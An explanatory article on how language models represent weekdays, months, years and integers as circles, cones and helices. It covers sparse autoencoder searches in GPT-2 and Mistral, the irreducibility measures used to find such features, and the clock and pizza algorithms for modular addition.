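# Circular and periodic representations of days, months and numbers in language models

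## What a circular feature is and what a sparse autoencoder does

Circular features are patterns in a language model's internal activity that place the values of a repeating quantity, such as the days of the week, in order around a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports such circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists three models (GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B) that place the numbers in two-digit additions on a spiral. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the internal activity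 into single directions, so it needs at least two of them to represent a circle.

### Activations and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, alternate with multilayer perceptrons, which transform the vector at each position separately. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

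Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so the vector after any layer is the token embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. "Activation" here means the vector for one token at one layer, nearly always in the residual stream. For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", a model has an activation for "Monday" at every layer, and the later ones may contain information that the earlier ones lack.

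The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. If one rotated the whole space and rotated the weights of every layer to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so an individual entry is inherently no more meaningful than any other direction. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions and planes within the space.

### The linear representation hypothesis

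The idea that directions carry meaning is older than today's models. In early word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed direction stood for gender. The pattern was inconsistent. Lee and colleagues recount that one set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

The modern version, the linear representation hypothesis, has historically had two parts. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The first part of the hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to one direction in activation space. The second is that an activation is a sparse sum of such features:

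x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

Here x is the activation, each v is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength. "Sparse" means that almost all the strengths are zero for any token, because a piece of text expresses few of the things a model can represent.

Sparsity also allows a model to hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each feature interferes slightly with others, but this does limited harm as long as few are active together. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many dimensions are needed to recover m features when at most k are active at once. A decoder that can use any procedure needs roughly k log(m/k) dimensions. A linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums, needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly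 as fast as k². The linear case applies to a layer that begins with a weighted sum of the residual stream. Even with a linear decoder, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for a fixed k.

It is still unclear how much of the hypothesis is true. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Circular features are relevant to the strong version. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that the evidence supports the weak version and describe the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

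### Placing a cycle on a circle

Suppose a model stored the weekday along one direction, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1 and so on up to Sunday at 6. Sunday and Monday would be six units apart even though they are consecutive days, and the midpoint between them would be 3, which is Thursday. Starting the week on another day would only move this gap to a different pair of consecutive days.

Two dimensions remove it. Number the days d = 0 for Monday to d = 6 for Sunday and send each to the point

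circle(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

When the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Both are 0.87 from Monday, while Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), is 1.95 away. The midpoint between Sunday and Monday lies just inside the circle, at the angle halfway between the two days. Moving forward two days is a rotation of two sevenths of a turn from any starting day, so Saturday needs no special rule for the end of the week.

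A single threshold can also isolate any day on the circle. If we project all seven points onto Monday's direction, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so a threshold at 0.8 isolates Monday. On the line, a single threshold can isolate only the first or last day.

In a real model, the circle lies in a plane within a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For day d of the week, the activation is the sum of cos(2πd/7) times one direction, sin(2πd/7) times another, and everything else the model has stored about that token. A circular feature is a two-dimensional feature like this one, whose angle encodes the value.

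The same construction works for integers. A number n is stored as the cosine and sine of 2πn/T, where the period T is the distance after which the pattern repeats. The pair of directions that holds these two values is a Fourier feature. For n = 14 and T = 10, the angle is 1.4 turns, equivalent to 0.4 of a turn, which gives the point (−0.81, 0.59). The numbers 4, 24 and 34 share that point, so this feature records the last digit. At T = 12, the angle is one turn and a sixth, which gives (0.5, 0.87). The numbers 2 and 26 share this point with 14, just as 14:00 is two o'clock on a 12-hour clock. Together, the two features narrow the number down to 14, 74, 134 and so on, because both patterns repeat at once only every 60 steps. Adding a linear coordinate for the number's overall size turns the circle into a helix.

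### Finding a shape and testing whether the model uses it

Nobody can look at a space of several thousand dimensions directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Most published circles are two-dimensional plots of activations along two of these directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that PCA needs a fixed notion of distance to rank the directions, so stretching some axes can change which come first.

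Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a linear probe requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the activation's entries to predict it. To look for a weekday circle, the researcher fits two weighted sums, one for the cosine and one for the sine of the day's angle on the circle, and checks the predictions on activations not used in the fitting.

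Both methods can find a circle that plays no role in the model's behaviour. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used ones and zeros to record which common words occurred in each chunk of a Wikipedia corpus, then applied PCA to the twelve entries for the months. The months formed a circle, although no neural network was involved. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but when Engels and colleagues tested it with prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems right. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12.

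Researchers get evidence about whether a model uses a feature from interventions, in which they change an activation during a forward pass and observe the output. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from a run on a different prompt. For example, an experimenter might replace the activation for "Monday" with the one for "Friday" and measure how far the logits shift towards the answer that fits Friday. Steering moves the activation towards a chosen value, usually by adding a multiple of a fixed vector.

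No single fixed vector can move every day on a circle forward by one. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), so adding the first step to Thursday does not give Friday. The experimenter has to set the point on the circle directly. The direction a probe finds is also not necessarily the right one to push along. Doubling the scale of an axis doubles a displacement along it, but a probe's weight on that axis has to halve to give the same answer. Yao and colleagues use this difference to argue that displacements and probe weights are separate kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

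An intervention that produces the expected answer may affect several features at once, or work through a pathway the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence that a representation influences the output, but not as an explanation of how the model computes that output.

### Sparse autoencoders

PCA, probes and patching are most useful to someone who already suspects that a feature exists. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of searching without a list. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that researchers train on millions of activations to rebuild each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Up to notation, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give its two steps as

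z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder, the first line, takes the activation x, subtracts a learned offset b, multiplies by a matrix E and adds a second offset c. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. This gives z, a list much longer than x. Each position in the list is a latent, and the number there is the latent's activation strength. The decoder, the second line, multiplies each strength by that latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds everything up to get the reconstruction x̂. Many papers call the latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the autoencoder has learned and what the language model represents.

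Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, S, is a penalty for using too many latents. The standard design penalises the sum of the strengths rather than the number of nonzero strengths, because that number stays constant under small changes in z and so provides no gradient for training. It also fixes the length of every decoder direction, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the autoencoder any sparser. Two later designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes every entry below a learned threshold and penalises the number of nonzero strengths, with a workaround for the missing gradient.

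Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures what the reconstruction misses:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and both sums run over a test set. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an autoencoder that always returned the average would score 1. The two numbers pull against each other, because a larger budget of active latents normally makes it easier to rebuild the activation. A comparison of FVU between two autoencoders means little unless their L0 is similar.

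The decoder's formula has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of features. An SAE can therefore represent a circle only by combining single directions, for example by using many latents that are each active on a short arc of the circle.

### Two senses of "linear"

Whether circles count against the linear representation hypothesis depends partly on what "linear" means. The weekday circle lies in a plane, so two weighted sums of the model's activations are enough to find a day's position on it. That makes the circle linear in one sense, but not in the stricter sense that requires a feature to lie along a single direction.

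After the first version of the weekday paper appeared, Chris Olah, whose group at Anthropic had helped popularise the hypothesis, addressed the ambiguity in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the group's earlier definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity requires that when two features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors, and that when a feature is stronger, its vector grows longer without changing direction. A circle around the origin can satisfy both requirements. Each weekday has its own ray from the centre, the distance along the ray gives the intensity, and only a change of angle changes the day. Olah considered mathematical linearity the deeper property because most interpretability methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features,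 whereas a failure of addition or scaling would reopen basic questions such as how to think about a model's weights.

Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction in a footnote to the final version of the weekday paper. They explain that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but "non-linear" in that the subspace has more than one dimension. They also require features to meet a statistical condition, irreducibility, which excludes planes that combine two separate one-dimensional features. Lee and colleagues also mean the claim about single directions when they list circles among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis.

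Prieto and colleagues are less sure that mathematical linearity holds for circular features. They argue that if a direction represents a cosine, doubling the coordinate gives a different cosine, or an impossible one above 1, rather than a stronger version of the same value. This objection works if the feature is the cosine alone. But if the feature is the cosine and sine together, doubling both moves the point farther from the origin without changing its angle, so it still represents the same day. Which description fits a given model has to be tested, since it depends on whether the later layers respond to the angle or to each coordinate separately.

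According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), circular PCA plots are also consistent with one-dimensional "atomic" features alone, as long as the curve can be rebuilt from them. Olah similarly granted that any multi-dimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, and suggested looking at what the model represents between the named points. If it represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one continuous feature over seven separate features that happen to be arranged in a ring.

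## Finding circles for weekdays, months and years in GPT-2 and Mistral

### Earlier hints of periodic structure

Researchers came across periodic structure in language models before anyone searched for it systematically. GPT-2 tracks word order by adding a learned vector to each token's embedding, with a separate vector for each of the 1,024 possible positions in the prompt. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to these vectors. In GPT-2 small, three of 768 directions account for about 90% of the variance, and the positions form a helix along them. Yedidia plotted nine GPT-2 models, and all except GPT-2 XL have a clear helix. The helix looks like a circle from one end, but it represents a token's position in the prompt, not its meaning.

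A second hint came from attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "3" into "4". They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the vectors that one such head reads in Pythia-1.4B, and found ten directions, one for each last digit. The direction for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "February" and "twelve". They also trained a linear probe to predict a number's remainder after division by ten, and it was right for 94 of 102 tokens of other kinds, such as number words, Roman numerals and months. Weekdays fitted the pattern badly. Friday, Saturday and Sunday were among the probe's eight failures, and adding or subtracting the ten directions did not turn one weekday into another. Gould and colleagues treated the ten directions as separate one-dimensional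 features, though they might lie around a ring, since a remainder repeats every ten steps.

### When a feature counts as two-dimensional

A plane can hold two unrelated one-dimensional features, such as "this text is in French" and "this text is about football". Engels and colleagues exclude such planes with an irreducibility condition.

They treat a feature as a function that sends some inputs to points in a space of one or more dimensions. For weekdays, the inputs are tokens that name a day and the outputs are points in a plane. Ordinary text contains some of these tokens more often than others, so it gives the points a probability distribution. We may then rotate the coordinates, shift them by a constant, and divide them into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift make at least one of these equations true:

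separable: p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

mixture: p(a, b) = w · p₁(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b)

In a separable feature, a gives no information about b. Engels and colleagues give the example of latitude and longitude, which are independent even though a place name activates both. For real place names they are only roughly independent, because cities cluster on continents. Any Gaussian cloud of points is also separable, since some rotation always removes the correlation between its coordinates.

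In a mixture, b is exactly zero for a share w of the inputs, where w lies strictly between 0 and 1. δ(b) is a distribution with all its weight at b = 0, and the two parts of the sum must not overlap. The breed of a dog is an example, if the model has one direction per breed and only one of them is active at a time. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible.

The mixture equation is too strict to apply as it stands. Suppose the seven weekdays are noiseless points at the corners of a regular heptagon. A line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the points. If b measures the distance from that line, b is zero for those two days, so the heptagon counts as a mixture under the equation. Real activations contain noise, so hardly any point would fall exactly on a line, and even the dog breeds would not satisfy the equation. Engels and colleagues replaced the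 yes-or-no definition with two measures of degree.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two groups of coordinates that any rotation can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information is the number of bits that one coordinate provides about the other, so a perfectly separable feature scores 0. At most angles of the noiseless heptagon, one coordinate is enough to identify the day, which takes log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. At the most favourable angles, six of the days form three pairs, each sharing a first coordinate, which lowers the heptagon's score to 1.95 bits.

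The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin strip:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The direction v and the offset c define a line, and the maximum is over all such lines. A point's distance from the line is proportional to v·f + c. The strip extends on each side of the line by ε times the root-mean-square distance, with ε = 0.1 in the experiments. A higher index means the feature is more of a mixture.

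The thinnest strip that can hold three corners of a heptagon of radius 1 is 0.38 wide. At ε = 0.1, a strip across the heptagon is never wider than about 0.25, so it holds at most two corners and the index is 2/7, or 0.29. A seven-way one-hot code gives each day its own coordinate, with the value 1 for that day and 0 for the others. Monday's coordinate is zero on the six other days, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. Points that fill a circle evenly would score about 0.22, slightly below the heptagon.

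A low index in one plane does not rule out a one-hot code in the full space. Projecting the seven one-hot points onto the two directions with entries cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7) gives a regular heptagon. But in a one-hot code every day is equally far from every other, so PCA would be no more likely to pick this plane than one that puts the days in a scrambled order. A circle in calendar order in the leading components therefore means that the model stores neighbouring days more similarly than distant ones.

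### Superposition with planes

The linear representation hypothesis describes an activation as a sparse sum of directions. Engels and colleagues propose a version, the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, in which the parts of the sum can have more than one dimension:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Each f is now a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a point on the weekday circle, and each V is a matrix whose columns span the subspace where the model represents that feature. The features must be irreducible, and nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Their subspaces must also be nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from any two different subspaces has absolute value at most δ, a small number.

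They proved that a space of d dimensions can hold a number of such subspaces that grows exponentially with d. The guaranteed number falls quickly as the features gain dimensions, because the exponent contains d divided by the square of the feature's dimension. Their upper limit is far higher, so the proof does not establish how much capacity a model loses by using planes instead of single directions.

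The hypothesis requires subspaces to be nearly perpendicular, which may be wrong for related features. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small autoencoder to compress their records of word occurrence. It gave "Christmas" and "summer" directions close to those of the months they occur with, and the presence of "December" then helped it reconstruct "Christmas". If language models do the same, the month plane overlaps with the directions for seasons and holidays, and the hypothesis holds at best between largely unrelated features.

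### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues argued that a sparse autoencoder should represent a circle with a large group of latents whose directions are similar. A dictionary with only two latents for the weekday plane would need both to reconstruct nearly every weekday, and would incur the sparsity penalty for both each time. With more latents, the autoencoder can spread many directions around the circle and use only those near the angle for the given weekday.

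When trained on points from a single circle, a tiny autoencoder with two latents used both for every point, while one with ten latents spread them around the circle and used only some of them for each point.

One can then find the latents for one circle by comparing their directions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. If ten latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.81. Latents on opposite sides have a similarity of −1, but a method that links each latent to its neighbours can still collect the whole ring.

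For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used Joseph Bloom's published autoencoders. They sorted the roughly 25,000 latents at layer 7 into 1,000 clusters by spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own autoencoders on over a billion tokens, at layers 8, 16 and 24. Each had 65,536 latents, too many for spectral clustering to be practical. At layer 8 they linked every latent to the two most similar ones, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and counted each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents.

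A low threshold merges everything into a single cluster and a high one isolates every latent, but the weekday cluster persisted over a fairly wide range in between. At 0.5, a flat ring of five evenly spaced latents would be split into separate clusters, because neighbours would have a cosine similarity of only 0.31. Later work has criticised cosine similarity as a basis for grouping latents, and Engels and colleagues suggested combining it with Jaccard similarity, a measure of overlap.

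The next step isolates what each cluster contributes. For a cluster C, they ran activations through the autoencoder, set every latent outside C to zero, and kept the remaining sum:

x̂_C = sum of zᵢdᵢ over the latents i in C

Here zᵢ is a latent's strength and dᵢ is its decoder direction. They ignored activations where no latent in the cluster was active. For a cluster of weekday latents, this leaves mainly tokens related to weekdays and removes most of the information in their activations other than the day. They then applied PCA to the results and looked for shapes in the leading components.

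As a check, they made an artificial data set with two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. They trained an autoencoder with 64 latents, asked for two clusters, and recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy case, because each point lay on only one circle and the researchers knew how many clusters to request.

### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

The circles for weekdays and months in both models, and for years in GPT-2, all follow calendar order.

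The order probably did not arise by chance. If we ignore the starting point and direction, seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, and twelve points in almost 20 million. A search through enough planes could find a correct weekday circle by coincidence, but a correct month circle would be very unlikely to appear by chance, even in a search through thousands of clusters.

Engels and colleagues recognised the GPT-2 circles by eye, then tested whether their two indices would have picked them out. They projected each cluster onto components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, and averaged each index over these planes. Their main score is the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. As an alternative, they ranked the clusters on each index separately and took each cluster's better rank.

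| Circle | GPT-2 rank of 1,000, main score | GPT-2 rank, alternative score | Mistral, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 9 | 8 | Found, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday |
| Months | 28 | 105 | Found, with seasons among the months |
| Years 1900–1999 | 15 | 12 | Not found |

The months' rank depends heavily on how the indices are combined. Their rank of 105 under the alternative score means they were outside the top 50 on both indices, and did well on the main score only because they were fairly good on each. The estimates are also rough, because the researchers computed mutual information by sorting the points into a grid of 1,600 cells, and with few points such a grid gives a positive value even for independent coordinates. The scores can reduce a thousand clusters to a list a person could inspect, but they cannot identify a circle. Eight clusters scored higher than the weekdays,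 and none had an equally clear interpretation.

The extra points in Mistral fall where one would expect. For example, tokens for "winter" lie between December and January. Engels and colleagues also found that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday towards its neighbours, though later experiments raise doubts about what that shift means.

The days also formed a circle when Mistral's own layer 8 activations for questions such as "Two days from Monday is" were projected into the plane that the search had found. This test was needed because the plots show the output of an autoencoder, which might have produced the circle itself. Interventions in the same plane also changed Mistral's answers.

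The years are less clearly circular, and a bent line describes their arrangement better. Years do not repeat, and a closed circle would place 1999 next to 1900. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) describe the same arrangement as a U. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that recent years are farther apart in GPT-2 small, as on a logarithmic scale.

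### How rare such features are

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 of the Mistral clusters. They found three clear cases in GPT-2 and two in Mistral, and said they did not know why there were so few. Perhaps they failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most such features have more than two dimensions, the clustering was too weak to find them, or few exist.

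Their search method makes it hard to choose between these explanations. They inspected one layer of each model and judged clusters mostly from two-dimensional plots. Circles of calendar words are unusually easy to recognise in such plots because every reader knows the order of the words. A circle for some quantity without a familiar order could look like a shapeless cloud. The search therefore shows that irreducible features exist in these models, at least by this statistical definition, but gives little idea of how many there are. The definition also does not test whether a model uses a feature. Engels and colleagues considered an alternative based on interventions, but it requires a particular set of prompts and so cannot guide an open-ended search.

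### A cone rather than a flat ring

In most of the plots, the circle appears in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, and the circle's radius grows with it, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone.

A simple model shows how a cone can arise. Suppose that the latent for each day has a direction with two parts, one shared by all weekdays and one that depends on the day's angle θ:

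d(θ) = u + cos(θ)e₁ + sin(θ)e₂

Here u, e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. When the latent has strength s, it contributes s·d(θ). A larger s moves the point along u and away from the centre of the circle at the same rate, without changing the angle. Each day is then a ray from the origin, and the seven rays lie on a cone.

The shared part also makes the latents easier to cluster. On a flat circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 between consecutive days and −0.90 between the most distant days. Adding the shared part raises these values to 0.81 and 0.05.

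An autoencoder multiplies fixed directions by strengths that are never negative, so its reconstructions tend to form rays whatever the model does. Evidence that the radius carries information in a model therefore has to come from the model's own activations. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and read the activation at the final full stop. When the wording favoured both days equally, the points were on average 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when it indicated a single day, but they stayed near the angle of one of the two days. The radius in Llama thus varies with how definite the day is. It is unknown whether the intensity in the GPT-2 plots has the same meaning.

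### Calendar circles in other models

Researchers have since found weekday and month circles in several other models, and with methods that do not use a sparse autoencoder. Engels and colleagues found them in Llama 3 8B by applying PCA directly to the activations for calendar questions, although the circles were visible in only some layers.

Gupta and colleagues worked in the full residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, which avoids the risk of picking two components that happen to show a circle. They averaged the activations for each weekday over many sentences and looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages. In every case, the route visited the days in calendar order. In one set of Llama prompts, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, close to the 51 degrees that would separate seven evenly spaced days. Yedidia saw no clear position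 helix in GPT-2 XL, so the weekday ring does not seem to depend on one.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) trained circular probes on Llama 3.1 8B and recovered circles for weekdays, months and the hours of a 24-hour clock. The circles were present across layers at the token that names the day, month or hour. At the end of the question, where the model produces its answer, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only from about layer 22 of 32. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) also found cyclic arrangements of weekdays and months in this model. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that months also form a circle in simple word embeddings.

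The widest comparison across models comes from Tiblias and colleagues, who tested a circle against other possible shapes. They gave models short stories about three people, each with a date, such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", followed by a question about who was first. They numbered the dates from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. If the dates lie on a circle of radius 1, the distance between two of them should be

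d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

where δ is the difference between their numbers. This gives 0 for 31 December and 1 January, and 2 for dates half a year apart.

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling finds, for each candidate shape, the linear projection of the activations into three dimensions whose distances best match those the shape predicts. It then measures the mismatch on held-out dates. The candidates included lines, logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles and unordered clusters. For calendar dates, a circle fitted best in Qwen2.5 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, the best fit was a variant of the circle that measures distance in steps around the loop instead of in a straight line.

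This method can only rank the shapes that a researcher supplies, and the scores were often close. Tiblias and colleagues had to repeat the comparison on 500 resampled versions of their results before one shape was clearly best for each task. But randomly shuffled labels gave a poor fit, so the projection does not produce a good score for just any data.

The shape also changed with the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the dates formed a circle at the last token of the prompt when the question asked who was first, but formed separate clusters there when the same story ended with "The only person born in spring is". Adding noise to the subspace the method had found lowered the model's accuracy, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. Equal noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect, so the model evidently uses the date information in the subspace the method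 found. But noise scrambles a date whatever shape the dates form, so this experiment doesn't show whether the circular shape itself affects the answer.

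## Helices and Fourier features for integers

### Small transformers trained on modular addition

The first evidence that transformers calculate with circles came from small models trained only on modular addition, which keeps just the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. These models start with a random vector for each number, so their inputs don't initially indicate that 4 comes after 3.

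These models often fit their training examples early but answer new problems correctly only much later, a delay called grokking. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) plotted the embeddings during training and found that the models generalised at about the same time as the embeddings became structured. They explained the link with a toy network for ordinary addition, which adds the two numbers' embeddings and passes the result to a decoder. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 produce the same vector, so a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. When the toy network learned modular addition, the embeddings formed a circle.

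Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer uses such circles. It learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and reached nearly perfect accuracy on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the data. The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The attention and perceptron layers then combine the two inputs according to the angle-addition identities:

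cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the point for a, rotated by the angle for b. As with the weekdays, sums that pass the end of the cycle need no special rule.

To produce an answer, the model gives each candidate c a logit based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct remainder. This last step is a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the model can store in its weights. The earlier step is harder, since it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

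With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so when the model adds the five cosines, only the right answer is at the peak of all five.

Several checks support this account. The matrix that converts the perceptron's neurons into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted functions of a + b explain 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along those directions. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

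### The clock and the pizza

Models can also add on a circle without multiplying. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the procedure above the clock algorithm, and describe a second one that starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points:

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all give 4. The midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the clock face lies towards 2 o'clock from the centre for the first two pairs, and towards 8 o'clock for the third. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, and every other total has its own line. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, which is like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices.

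Doubling the midpoint's angle turns both 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock into 4 o'clock, the correct answer. A network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For 5 + 11 and 4 + 10, both midpoints are at the centre, although the answers are 4 and 2. The logits show this weakness:

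clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer model on addition modulo 59. In the model with fixed attention weights, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from each main circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%. This model's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The model with ordinary attention behaved as the clock formula predicts and had perfect accuracy with three circles.

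In their experiments, models with stronger attention were more likely to learn the clock, and those with wider layers were more likely to learn the pizza. Only about 34% of the one-layer models that solved the task met their strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12% for models with two to four layers.

A periodic code can also go unnoticed if the numbers are in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that small transformers trained on modular multiplication seem to use every frequency until the numbers are ordered by discrete logarithm, when only a few remain. A number's discrete logarithm is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. The model multiplies by adding these exponents around a circle. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1.

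### Why ordinary addition can use several circles

Decimal notation has cycles, even though ordinary addition does not wrap around. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the last digit repeats every ten steps. Researchers have found that pretrained language models represent numbers using periodic features whose periods suit this notation, especially 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To see why a model might need several periods, consider the numbers 27 and 28 on circles of radius 1:

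| Period | Point for 27 | Point for 28 | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.00 |
| 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | 1.18 |
| 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.62 |
| 100 | (−0.13, 0.99) | (−0.19, 0.98) | 0.06 |

Period 2 separates consecutive integers best, but it gives all odd numbers the same point. Period 100 distinguishes all the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbouring points are so close that a little noise can confuse them. The long period gives a number's approximate size, which the short periods make precise.

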